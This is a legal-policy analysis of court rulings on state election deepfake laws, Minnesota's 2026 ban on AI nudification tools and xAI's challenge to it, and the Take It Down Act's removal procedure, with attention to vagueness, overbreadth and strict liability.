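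Judge Susan Watters ruled that the promised dismissals did not end the case, and on 16 September she granted a preliminary injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and would probably fail strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored. The plaintiffs had also claimed that the law was vague, but a preliminary injunction needs only one claim that is likely to succeed, and the reported one is free speech. Montana's case is therefore weak support for the view that such laws are vague.

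| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana SB 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or target | "Reasonably likely" harm to reputation or electoral prospects, or to confidence in the result | "Risk" of harm to reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing votes | Negative AI-generated advertisements without a disclaimer |
| Period | 120 days before an election | About nine months of each election year | 60 days before voting begins |
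| Who could act | Officials and any recipient | Officials, people depicted, candidates, voter groups | Officials, including on candidates' complaints |
| Free speech ruling | Failed strict scrutiny | Failed strict scrutiny; overbroad | Likely to fail strict scrutiny |
| Vagueness | Vague on its face | Vague | Pleaded; not the reported ground |
| Stage | Final judgment | Final judgment | Preliminary injunction |

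### Why likely harm is hard to judge

Mendez objected to California's standard mainly because nobody can say in advance whether a fake will help or harm a candidate. He imagined a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders and amnesty for undocumented immigrants. It might delight the candidate's supporters and put off everyone else, so its effect would depend on who saw it. O'Brien's picture of Trump endorsing Green has the same problem, since it could lose Green some Democratic votes and win him some Republican ones. The flags on Bartel's mailers could also help a legislator in one district and hurt the same person in another.

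Hawaii's alternative wording avoided this difficulty by covering fakes that change how people vote, whichever way the votes shift, so speakers did not have to predict the direction. But most political speech aims to change how people vote, so the clearer wording covered much more of it and made the law more overbroad.

Neither law specified how great or how likely a harm had to be. Suppose that 7,500 voters see a post and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing their vote because of it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^7500, or more than 99.9%, but the chance that the post changes the result of a statewide race may be close to zero. Almost every widely seen post therefore qualifies if "risk" means the chance of influencing anyone, and almost none does if it means the chance of affecting the result. Mendez cited a federal appeals judge's remark that a ban on practices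 "likely to harm" was "pretty vague", partly because it set no threshold.

Park gave two reasons why a risk standard is worse than a requirement of actual harm. Speakers must rely on their own risk assessments instead of a clear rule, and officials must make judgements that may reflect their own politics. The second reason is stronger. Requiring actual harm would not tell speakers exactly what is allowed either, because they cannot know before posting a video whether it will do harm. But whoever brought the case would have to prove that harm had occurred, so most jokes would be safe because they do none. Under a risk standard, an official can bring a case over a video that nobody believed.

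The two judges used the same point to reject the states' comparison with defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows legislatures to punish. Defamation and fraud typically require proof of real damage, and fraud also requires that someone relied on the lie.

The law's mental state requirement did little to narrow it here, though Hawaii argued that the requirement sufficiently limited the law. O'Brien said that she intended her posts to persuade people not to vote for Green, or did not care whether they did. Almost anyone who makes political satire during a campaign could say the same, so a test of whether speakers disregarded the risk of changing votes excludes very few of them. Park concluded that the requirement made the central prohibition less clear.

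When Mendez asked at the hearing whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, the video that had started the case, California's counsel took no position. The state had said earlier that a voter could have taken the video for real. Mendez accepted that every law has borderline cases, but he treated the state's inability to classify this one as evidence that the law lacked a workable standard.

### Enforcement by viewers and rivals

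An unclear standard matters more when more people can sue under it. A defamation suit must come from the person whose reputation suffered, but AB 2839 let any recipient of the content sue, and made suing cheaper by letting plaintiffs claim legal fees. A popular parody could have created thousands of potential plaintiffs, many of them supporters of the politician it mocked. Mendez wrote that the law allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar" and created a real risk of malicious lawsuits.

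In the formula given earlier, private enforcement raises *q*, the chance of a lawsuit, even if the chance of losing stays the same. It also removes a safeguard, because an attorney general's published policy on satire or promise not to prosecute a particular speaker does not bind a voter who has an independent right to sue.

Hawaii's law let fewer private parties sue, but the list was still long. The people depicted could claim damages, as could any organisation that represented voters "likely to be deceived". Candidates could ask a court to stop a post that was only likely to injure them. Park took all these potential litigants into account when she decided that the law's challengers had reason to fear it.

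Montana's experience suggests that the concern is realistic, although the complaints there went to a regulator, not a court. The complaints about Bartel's mailers came from the candidates he had criticised. The first was made in April 2026, but the commissioner did not call the mailers satire until August, after the primary campaign in which Bartel had used them. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that Watters based her finding of a legitimate fear of enforcement on those complaints and the commissioner's response to them. Minnesota's narrow reading of its law helped defeat Kohls's lawsuit, but Montana's narrow reading came too late to do the same because the committee had already been investigated.

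A legislator who appears on a leaflet holding a flag she never held has a better claim to object than a stranger does. Allowing only people in her position to sue would have removed much of the problem with AB 2839. Mendez suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates actually harmed by unprotected falsehoods.

### Labels on satire

All three states let speakers comply by adding a disclaimer. Senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored the Montana law, defended it on that basis. "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure," she said, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*.

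In California, a satirist could avoid liability by stating that the work had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in lettering of a prescribed size. Mendez found that in many videos the notice would fill the screen. Hawaii had no exemption for satire, but anyone could avoid its ban by adding a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay visible throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest text on screen. Audio needed a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and the end. Someone who edited existing material also had to cite the original source.

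American courts treat compelled speech much like banned speech because both change the content of what a person says. Rules that compel speech outside advertising and commerce therefore usually face strict scrutiny, even if the required statement is true. California asked for the milder test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures. Mendez refused because any words the state adds to satire become part of the creative work. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and Park repeated the line.

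The phrase overstates the case against labels in general. Kohls put "PARODY" in his own video's title, so he evidently did not think every label would ruin the joke. But he chose that word himself and kept it outside the video. Having to cover a politician's face with a notice in the largest type on the screen is much more intrusive. The size rules in California and Hawaii were therefore easy to challenge, whereas a short notice in the caption would be a closer question.

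California offered to drop the size rule for labels and keep the rest, but Mendez declined. He reasoned that if the labelling rule survived alone, satire would need a notice while material meant to deceive would not, although deception was what the state was worried about. Because he objected to singling out humour, his ruling leaves open what a court would do with a modest label required on every realistic fake of a candidate. Strict scrutiny would probably still apply.

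### Counter-speech and the states' reply

In all three cases, the courts accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. California had the best evidence. Its legislature had considered the robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and told people not to vote. The state's expert also cited research showing that political deepfakes can confuse voters and discourage voting. Hawaii's legislature had apparently not considered any examples, and Park found that no study in evidence supported its claim that deepfakes lead to electoral violence, but expert testimony on confusion and distrust was enough to establish the interest.

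The states lost because the judges thought that milder measures might work, mainly counter-speech, which means answering a falsehood instead of banning it. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) traces the counter-speech doctrine to the Supreme Court case *Whitney v. California* (1927), which contains a statement that the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time" to expose it through discussion.

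The states' best argument was that corrections come too late. Both California and Hawaii relied on an expert named Alvarez, who testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and that fact-checking by ordinary users reduces its spread. In California, another plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, and to Grok, xAI's chatbot, as tools that already work at scale.

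The argument that candidates lack time to respond is strongest for a fake released the night before a vote, and it weakens as the restricted period grows. Hawaii's ban covered February, when a candidate would have nine months to respond. Montana's period was only 60 days, but Watters still found that its law was probably not narrowly tailored.

Counter-speech also depends on people seeing the correction. A Community Note can appear beneath a post on X but not on a robocall or a leaflet, so user notes could not have corrected California's best example of harm. Mendez answered that a narrower law could deal with it. He suggested covering speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or provably false statements about when, where and how to vote. Hawaii already prohibits knowingly false information about those voting details and about a candidate's withdrawal.

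Neither suggestion covers a convincing fake of a candidate taking a bribe, published on the last weekend of a campaign. The candidate could sue for defamation, but a verdict two years later would not restore the lost votes. This is the most serious gap in the judges' reasoning, but Hawaii did little to exploit it. The state conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation, and it offered no evidence that existing laws were inadequate. The government has the burden of proof under strict scrutiny, so this lack of evidence counted against Hawaii. Another state with better evidence and a narrower law might do better.

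Park's treatment of the experts is also open to question. She noted that a judge deciding a case without a trial must not weigh evidence, but then found counter-speech viable "despite the competing evidence". Hawaii could argue that the experts' disagreement needed a trial. Her finding on voter education is more secure, because the state's own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes. He cautioned that education would take more resources than a ban, but the Supreme Court does not let states sacrifice speech for efficiency.

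Minnesota's law is still in force, but the appeals court decided the challenge to it on standing and delay, without ruling on the First Amendment. The law requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, rather than the likelihood standard that failed in California and Hawaii. People generally know their own intentions, so this gives them better notice than a standard that makes them estimate a risk. The intent requirement protects few satirists, though, since most want to influence the election.

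### Whom the orders protect

The three orders differ in reach. Mendez held all of AB 2839 unconstitutional, but his order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement by California's attorney general and secretary of state. Park's order bars the state officials in her case from enforcing Act 191 and does not limit that protection to the Babylon Bee and O'Brien. *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (O'Neil, 2026) reports that the Montana order covers Bartel and his committee.

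An order against officials also does not ordinarily bind private citizens. A voter in California or a candidate in Hawaii could in principle still sue under the state's law, and the defendant would have to pay a lawyer to raise the constitutional objection. The suit would probably fail, given the rulings, but the cost of defending it could deter someone with a few thousand followers from posting.

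All three judges sit in the Ninth Circuit, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Appeals from their rulings would go to the same appeals court, whose generous standing rule let O'Brien sue without posting anything. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where Kohls failed to establish standing. Part of the difference between the states' results therefore comes from where and how quickly the plaintiffs sued, not from the wording of the laws.

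Montana satirists outside Bartel's committee gained little direct benefit from his victory in the weeks before the November 2026 election. They could cite Watters's reasoning and the commissioner's view that the mailers were satire, but no court order prevented a rival candidate from filing a complaint about them if they left off the disclaimer.

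## Liability without knowledge in Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's election deepfake law applies only to people who know that a clip is fake or recklessly disregard the possibility. The state's 2026 ban on nudification tools, House File 1606, has no mental state requirement, and it regulates the companies that provide the tools instead of the people who use them. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, do it for them or advertise such a service. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to "access, download, or use" such a service (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*). People pictured can also sue for damages.

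Strict liability, meaning liability without a mental state requirement, makes the definition of "nudify" especially important, because a company that misjudges a picture is liable even if it acted in good faith. The definition depends on the term "intimate part", which the legislature took from a law on sexual touching.

### The harm behind the law

According to the Minnesota Attorney General, Molly Kelly, one of the three women who testified to legislators in February 2026, was six months pregnant when she learned that her husband's best friend of 20 years had made fake pornography of her. She stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures had spread. Megan Hurley, who also testified, missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to identify the man's other victims. Hurley had never taken or exchanged nude pictures, so ordinary caution could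 not have protected her.

Legislators also received material about cases involving children. At one school, 10th-grade girls told administrators that boys in their class had made fake explicit pictures of them and were sharing them. The US Justice Department prosecuted a Minnesota school employee who had photographed children in his care and used AI to turn the photographs into sexual images.

The best-known estimate of the problem's scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after X launched a one-click editing feature, or about 190 a minute, and that 23,000 of them showed children. The total may be too high. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out that the researchers did not examine users' prompts and could not tell whether a picture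 was already sexual before Grok edited it. But the problem is also large by xAI's own account. Its complaint says that in 2026 alone it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material.

The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). The state had a good reason to regulate toolmakers as well as users. More than half of victims do not know who made the pictures, according to RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organisation, so they have nobody to sue or report. The federal Take It Down Act does not fill this gap, because it covers only published images.

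### A definition borrowed from a law on touching

The bill originally defined "intimate part" more narrowly. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025), as introduced in February 2025, took the definition from section 604.32 of the state's statutes, which lets people sue over fake intimate images. That section lists the genitals, the pubic area, the anus and, for women, a partly or fully exposed nipple.

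By late March 2025, a committee draft of the Minnesota Legislature's companion bill had switched to section 609.341, part of the state's sexual assault law. That section covers the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". The enacted law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* (2026), kept section 609.341 as its source.

The assault law's list of intimate parts is reasonable for the crime it was written to define. A stranger's hand on someone's inner thigh is a violation, but a photograph of someone in running shorts may show the inner thigh innocently. Under the assault law, touching an intimate part generally counts as sexual contact only if the other person did not consent and the toucher had a sexual or aggressive intent. House File 1606 borrowed the list without either condition.

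The redrafting also narrowed the bill in one respect. The companion bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF1119* (2025), originally defined nudifying as revealing a new intimate part "or" producing a realistic depiction. The committee draft replaced "or" with "and", so an unrealistic cartoon of a naked senator no longer counted as nudifying.

The longer list has one advantage, which is that it covers more of the abuse that made Grok notorious. Musk promoted Grok's editing feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini, and many users then asked for pictures of women in bikinis. A bikini normally hides everything on the shorter list, so a ban that used that list would have missed much of this abuse. A woman whose colleagues circulate a realistic picture of her in a string bikini has a serious grievance, even though she is not nude in it.

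The table applies both lists to four realistic pictures of identifiable people, each made with an automatic AI tool from a photograph of the person fully clothed. Only the list of body parts differs between the columns.

| Picture | Enacted list (sexual-contact law) | Earlier list (intimate deepfake law) |
|---|---|---|
| Shirtless man | Probably covered: "breast of a human being" | Not covered |
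| Swimsuit advertisement with a well-known runner | Covered, on the state's reading | Not covered, unless a nipple or the pubic area shows |
| Medical picture of a skin graft on a patient's inner thigh | Covered | Not covered |
| Consenting adult's picture of herself | Covered in a bikini or nude | Covered only if nude |

A court could reasonably read "breast" to include or exclude the shirtless man's chest. In everyday English, people don't usually call a man's chest a breast, but the statute refers to "a human being" rather than a woman.

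If a brand uses an AI tool to redraw a fully clothed runner in a swimsuit for an advertisement, the company that provides the tool is liable even if the runner signed a contract and approved the pictures, because the law has no exception for consent. The state's lawyers say that a fully clothed person redrawn in a Speedo counts as nudified, and the runner's swimsuit is the same kind of change. The law does not apply if the brand photographs her in a swimsuit and uses AI only to change its colour, because the tool adds no body part.

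The ban does not cover a line drawing in a medical textbook, which is not realistic enough, or a lifelike picture of an invented patient, which shows no identifiable person. But it may cover an image that a surgeon generates to show a burn patient how her own leg will look after a skin graft. Cropping out her face may not help, because the enacted law treats a person as identifiable if she can recognise herself. Under the earlier list of body parts, the surgeon could generate an image of a thigh but not of a breast reconstruction that shows a nipple.

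An online shop that lets customers upload a photograph and see themselves in its swimwear has the same problem as the runner's sponsor, except that the customer asks for the picture and may be the only person who sees it. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Elizabeth Nolan Brown made this one of her main criticisms of the law.

The meaning of "original" is also unclear. The law covers a body part not depicted in "an original unaltered image" of the person. Suppose a competitive swimmer has posed in a Speedo many times, and a fan uploads a photograph of him in a suit and asks for the Speedo version. The tool has nudified him if only the uploaded photograph counts as an original, but not if any genuine photograph does, because earlier ones already show the same body parts. The state's lawyers appear to assume the first reading, since they write about what a person chose to show "in a particular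 image". Neither reading easily fits a picture generated from a written prompt alone, which has no uploaded original.

The law's main exception depends on the tool, regardless of what the picture shows. *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary for the Minnesota House, explains that the ban does not apply where a service requires "the substantial application of technological or artistic skill" by a human creator who directs and controls the output. The state's lawyers give Photoshop as an example of a permitted tool, but its users can either repaint a photograph by hand or fill in an area by typing a request. A company that sells such an editor has to decide whether its product "requires" skill when only some of its features do.

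### How strict liability multiplies doubt

These doubts matter more because each mistake can be expensive and the law doesn't excuse honest ones. Suppose Minnesotans ask a photo app for 100 pictures a month that would be illegal even under a narrow reading of "intimate part", and the app's filter stops 99% of them. One picture gets through, and the maximum penalty is $500,000. A literal reading also covers shirtless men, swimwear and thigh injuries. If these account for another 2,000 requests a month, the same filter would let through 21 of the 2,100 pictures, and the maximum penalty would rise to $10.5 million.

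If the app's owner sees a 10% chance that a court will choose the literal reading, the expected maximum is

0.9 × $0.5 million + 0.1 × $10.5 million = $1.5 million a month.

A one-in-ten doubt about the meaning of a few words has therefore tripled the company's exposure. The real risk is smaller, because $500,000 is the maximum and the attorney general might never sue over beach pictures. But a small company could avoid most of the added risk, and lose little income, by refusing every request for an image that shows much skin.

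With a knowledge requirement, the 21 missed pictures would create little risk, because the owner would not know the filter had missed them. But the requirement would not settle what the filter should look for. A company that deliberately allowed shirtless pictures would know what they showed, so it would still be liable if a court decided that "breast" includes a man's chest.

The statute is also unclear about how to count violations. According to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*, xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 nudified images could face $50 billion in penalties. This assumes one violation per image, but the statute penalises each "access, download, or use". Making 20 versions of one picture in an evening may count as one use or 20.

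In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing that risk would tend to sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. An AI company facing strict liability has the same reason to restrict lawful pictures.

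Minnesota can distinguish House File 1606, which is civil, from the Los Angeles ordinance, which was criminal. A bookseller also sells what other people have written, whereas Grok produces the pictures, and xAI can run a filter on every one. The state's lawyers argue that xAI clearly knows how to find illegal uses, since it counts and reports them, and so cannot "play the proverbial ostrich". This is a good argument against xAI, but it works less well against a two-person company with no moderation team, to which the same law applies.

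A separate bill from May, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), would have used the same definition of "nudify" and made it a crime to nudify an image of another person. The definition would have mattered even more under this bill, because the meaning of "breast" could have decided whether someone had committed a crime.

### Overbreadth, standing and speech

xAI's complaint, as AI Challenge Watch's list of its legal theories indicates, is about breadth, and the state's brief answers no separate claim that the law is vague. This suits xAI's strategy, because a company that called the law unclear would be inviting the court to save it with a narrow reading. xAI instead argues that the law plainly covers shirtless men and people in swimwear.

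The company objects that the law covers pictures with no nudity and has no exceptions for consent or for political, scientific, journalistic, artistic or medical work. The state generally answers that the law bans only one way of making such pictures, so a satirist can still use Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The state relies on *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court considered a teacher who wanted to break a DVD's copy protection to show a film clip in class. The court answered that she could play the DVD and fast-forward.

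The comparison works for a nude selfie, which a camera can also produce, but not for the burn patient, because nobody can photograph a skin graft that has not happened yet, or for someone who wants to see a swimsuit on her own body before buying it. The state's lawyers recommend Photoshop to the satirist partly because viewers could more easily identify the result as fake, but that reason is weak because the law does not cover obvious fakes.

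The state bases its explanation of the Speedo example on personal choice. A competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, but a fully dressed man whom a tool redraws in one does not. This sensibly explains why nudification is wrong, but it relies on consent, and the legislature did not include a consent test. By that principle, the runner in the swimsuit advertisement and the customer trying on a bikini are not harmed.

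xAI also mentions pictures of politicians swimming in the Lincoln Memorial's reflecting pool, like one that President Donald Trump posted of himself and Vice President JD Vance. The state's lawyers write that the ban does not cover the example, and they argue more generally that the realism test exempts all parody. But the test in House File 1606 differs from the one in the election deepfake law that the courts considered in *Kohls v. Ellison*. It asks whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the person shown, and not whether the event happened. A viewer may know that Trump never swam in the pool and still have no reason to doubt that the chest is his.

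### Whose speech is at stake

Minnesota also argues that xAI is the wrong plaintiff. A company can normally sue only over its own rights, and the state says images made with Grok are its users' speech. Overbreadth claims are an exception, but only if the plaintiff's interests match those of the people it speaks for. The state says xAI's interests don't match its users', because xAI prohibits them from nudifying real people and has sued some of them for it.

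The state's argument that xAI's interests conflict with its users' uses "nudify" in two senses. xAI's policy bans nudifying real people, which most readers would understand as undressing them, while the statute also covers images of a politician without a shirt. xAI's interests conflict with those of a user who wants to undress a classmate, but they match those of a user who wants an image of the shirtless politician, and the overbreadth claim concerns the second user's speech. The state adds that users could sue for themselves. But the law penalises only companies, so a user would have to show that losing a feature was an injury, and Kohls failed with a similar claim that a law had reduced the sharing of his videos.

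The state argues more broadly that providing an image generator is conduct, not speech. Its lawyers cite appeals court decisions on code for 3D-printed guns and on software that unlocks encrypted films, in which judges focused on what the software does. They also point out that xAI calls its image generator, Grok Imagine, a "tool" and a "product". xAI relies partly on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The state replies that the newspaper was itself a speaker.

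Both comparisons are imperfect. A ban on unlocking software applies regardless of which film is on the disc, whereas Minnesota's ban depends entirely on what the finished picture shows, which makes the state's claim to regulate only a function less convincing. A tax on ink made all newspaper printing more expensive, while Minnesota restricts one use of a tool that can still produce landscapes and coloring pages. The state's position also means that the attorney general can seek a penalty from xAI for Grok's pictures even though they don't count as the company's speech for constitutional purposes. Product liability law often works this way, but few products ordinarily produce political satire.

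A narrow reading could still save the law. Courts hearing a facial challenge must consider limiting constructions from a state's courts or enforcement agency. A Minnesota court might confine "breast" to women, or require bare skin where a swimsuit would now be enough. An exception for consent would be harder to create, because no word in the definition refers to consent. The attorney general's lawyers ask the federal court to look for a narrow reading, but they weaken that request by defending the Speedo example.

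### The case from July to November 2026

xAI sued on 27 July and asked two days later for a temporary restraining order, an emergency ruling to stop the law from taking effect on 1 August. On 31 July, Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused. Judge Donovan Frank of the federal district court in Minnesota pointed out that the governor had signed the law nearly three months earlier, and he concluded that such a delay suggested the harm was not immediate. He had asked both sides to agree to leave things as they were while he considered the case, but they could not. He scheduled a hearing for 19 August.

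The state's lawyers compared xAI with opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That ban was due to start on the same day, and its opponents sued in May and June and had a decision by 27 July. The comparison supports the charge that xAI delayed, but it does not show that the law was harmless to xAI. Companies often keep offering a product until the last moment because each week brings in customers.

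Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), he called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would examine them fully as the case went on. The state's motion to dismiss was also pending.

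xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted the suspension that he had refused. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays CBS Minnesota's report that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

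The order is a victory for xAI, but a poor guide to the final result. Courts deciding such requests normally consider whether the appeal is likely to succeed, so the judges probably saw some merit in it. They may have objected to the law's breadth or its strict liability, or they may have disagreed only with Frank's view of the delay. Like the orders against the election deepfake laws, this one would not ordinarily stop private lawsuits. In early November, Kosseff still described the appeal as undecided, and he expected it to clarify what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable.

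### What xAI switched off in Minnesota

xAI told the court that it would suspend features in Minnesota because it feared penalties. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, lists what the company says it did. It disabled Grok's "nudification capability" for users in the state and added Minnesota-specific limits to Grok Imagine. It also reported an increase of more than 10% in its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users.

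The change to the nudification capability is hard to interpret because xAI's rules already prohibited nudifying real people. If xAI uses "nudification" to mean only undressing people, it began enforcing its own policy more thoroughly in one state, and Minnesotans lost nothing they were entitled to. If it means everything the statute calls nudifying, Minnesotans also lost the ability to generate images of real people in swimwear and of shirtless politicians.

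The moderation figure is more useful because it suggests that users noticed a difference, but Ticong does not give a baseline. If xAI had been blocking 5% of editing prompts, a 10% rise would bring the share to 5.5%, or one more refusal in every 200 prompts. If the company meant ten percentage points, the share would be 15%. The figure also does not separate requests to undress a classmate from requests for a holiday picture.

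xAI is suing to overturn the law, so it has a reason to describe the effects as serious. In August the state's lawyers complained that its only evidence was one witness declaration and a policy document. But the changes to Grok also hurt xAI's case. The state cited xAI's ability to turn off the feature selectively as proof that complying was cheap, and the court considered the changes when assessing whether xAI needed emergency relief. A company inventing a burden would probably have chosen one less helpful to its opponent. It is therefore reasonable to believe that xAI restricted Grok in Minnesota, but how much lawful expression the restrictions removed is less certain.

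The law may not have been the only cause. In January 2026, months before Minnesota's vote, X announced limits on undressing people in pictures where the law forbids it, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. The later restrictions may only extend that policy to Minnesota, which would make them ordinary compliance.

Even if xAI did block lawful-looking swimsuit pictures, vague wording is not the most likely reason. xAI maintains that the statute clearly covers them. On that view, it would be obeying an overbroad law rather than over-complying with a vague one, although users lose the same pictures either way. Vagueness would be a better explanation if xAI had also blocked pictures that nobody thinks the law covers, such as a man in a T-shirt. xAI's records could settle this by showing which prompts Grok refused in Minnesota after 1 August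 but accepted elsewhere.

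## Removal duties and platform caution

xAI can check a picture as its own software makes it. A platform that hosts other people's posts usually learns of a disputed picture from a complaint, and it rarely knows who made the picture or whether the person shown agreed to it. Removal laws may give it two or three days to decide, or in India as little as two hours.

A short deadline makes an unclear definition more harmful because the platform has to act while it is still in doubt. Suppose a moderator puts the chance that the law requires removal at *p*. Let *F* be the expected penalty for wrongly keeping a post and *L* the platform's loss from wrongly deleting one. Keeping the post costs *pF* on average and deleting it costs (1 − *p*)*L*, so deletion is cheaper when

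*p* > *L* / (*F* + *L*).

The US Take It Down Act allows civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces its removal rules. If the FTC pursues one mistake in 100, the expected penalty *F* is about $531. If a wrongly deleted post costs the platform $10 in goodwill, the threshold for deletion is a 1.8% chance that the post is unlawful. A platform that cared only about money would therefore delete a picture it thought 98% likely to be lawful.

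A clear definition puts most pictures near 0 or 1, where the imbalance between the two costs rarely changes the decision, while an unclear one leaves more of them in between. *L* also varies with the user. Deleting a newspaper's post may cause a public dispute, but an unknown satirist can do little except complain, since platforms' terms and Section 230 usually defeat lawsuits over deleted posts.

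### One Act with two standards

The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions have been in force since May 2025, and platforms had to follow its removal provisions from 19 May 2026. Both use a definition of "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 federal law. The definition covers sexual acts and a list of body parts similar to the shorter list that Minnesota abandoned. The list is fairly clear, but it leaves out many of the bikini pictures that users made with Grok.

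The criminal part bans fakes only if they are "digital forgeries", which Congress required to be "indistinguishable" from an authentic picture when viewed "as a whole". Read literally, this is harder to meet than Minnesota's test of what a reasonable person would believe. A fake with a deformed hand, or with "AI" printed across one corner, is arguably distinguishable, even if colleagues recognise the woman and she is just as humiliated. Prosecutors can answer that "as a whole" means jurors should overlook small flaws. Because American courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, this uncertainty may leave victims unprotected more often than it deters lawful speech.

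The removal part covers an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person published without that person's consent. It never uses the term "digital forgery", and it omits most of the limits in the criminal part.

| | Criminal part, for fakes of adults | Removal part |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | "Indistinguishable" from an authentic picture | Not mentioned |
| Matters of public concern | Excluded | Not excluded |
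| Nudity the person chose to show in public or commercially | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Harm | Intended or caused | Not required |
| Who decides first | A prosecutor | The platform |
| Maximum sanction | Two years in prison and a fine | $53,088 per violation |

The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether its removal duty covers fakes. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that courts have not settled whether the 2022 law, which lets victims sue, applies to digital forgeries. The removal duty borrows that law's definition, so if the definition covers only real pictures, the duty might too. The better reading is that fakes count, because the Act defines a digital forgery as "any intimate visual depiction" made with software. The FTC and the platforms also read it that way.

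That reading protects victims, but it leaves the removal duty without a realism test. Suppose an artist posts a crude AI caricature of a naked mayor to mock a budget scandal. The criminal part does not apply, because nobody would mistake the picture for a photograph and it concerns a public matter. The mayor could still send a request that includes everything the removal part requires. So could a woman who went topless at a protest and later objected to a news photograph of her there. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, also concludes that the removal system may cover more content than the crime does.

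The removal duty is overbroad because it has no exception for matters of public concern, and the text cannot reasonably be read to include one. Separately, the duty is vague because it does not address realism.

### The 48-hour procedure

A person who wants a picture removed, or their authorised representative, must sign a request that identifies the picture, gives contact details and briefly states a good-faith belief that the picture is not consensual. The Act does not require proof of identity or a sworn statement, and its removal part sets no penalty for a false request. The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". It does not have to tell the person who posted the picture. The Act has no counter-notice, a formal reply that lets an uploader contest a removal, and never requires the platform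 to restore a lawful post.

The deadline applies only to a "valid" request, which could mean that the request is complete, or that it is also correct. On the second reading, a platform could refuse the mayor's request. *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down?*, a warning to clients from the law firm Reed Smith, leans toward the first reading. It says that one complaint showing that a valid request was made and the image is still live is enough to establish a violation. The Act is milder, since it penalises a failure to "reasonably comply". A platform that refused the mayor could argue that it had acted reasonably, but it could avoid the dispute by deleting the caricature.

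Congress also protected platforms from liability for removing lawful material, provided they act in good faith based on facts that make unlawful publication "apparent". A platform that deletes everything without looking may not meet that condition. But few uploaders have a legal claim against the platform in the first place.

The definition of a covered platform takes in services for the public that mainly provide a forum for users' content, including "messages", but excludes email. It is also debatable whether an encrypted messaging app is such a forum, and its operator cannot see the pictures it might have to remove.

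### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Apple, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May the FTC (2026) began enforcement and opened a website for complaints. It has also warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal.

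Those warnings concern whether a removal process exists, which is easy to check. None of them required the agency to interpret "indistinguishable" or decide whether a caricature counts. Criminal enforcement is further along, and *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, reports a first conviction.

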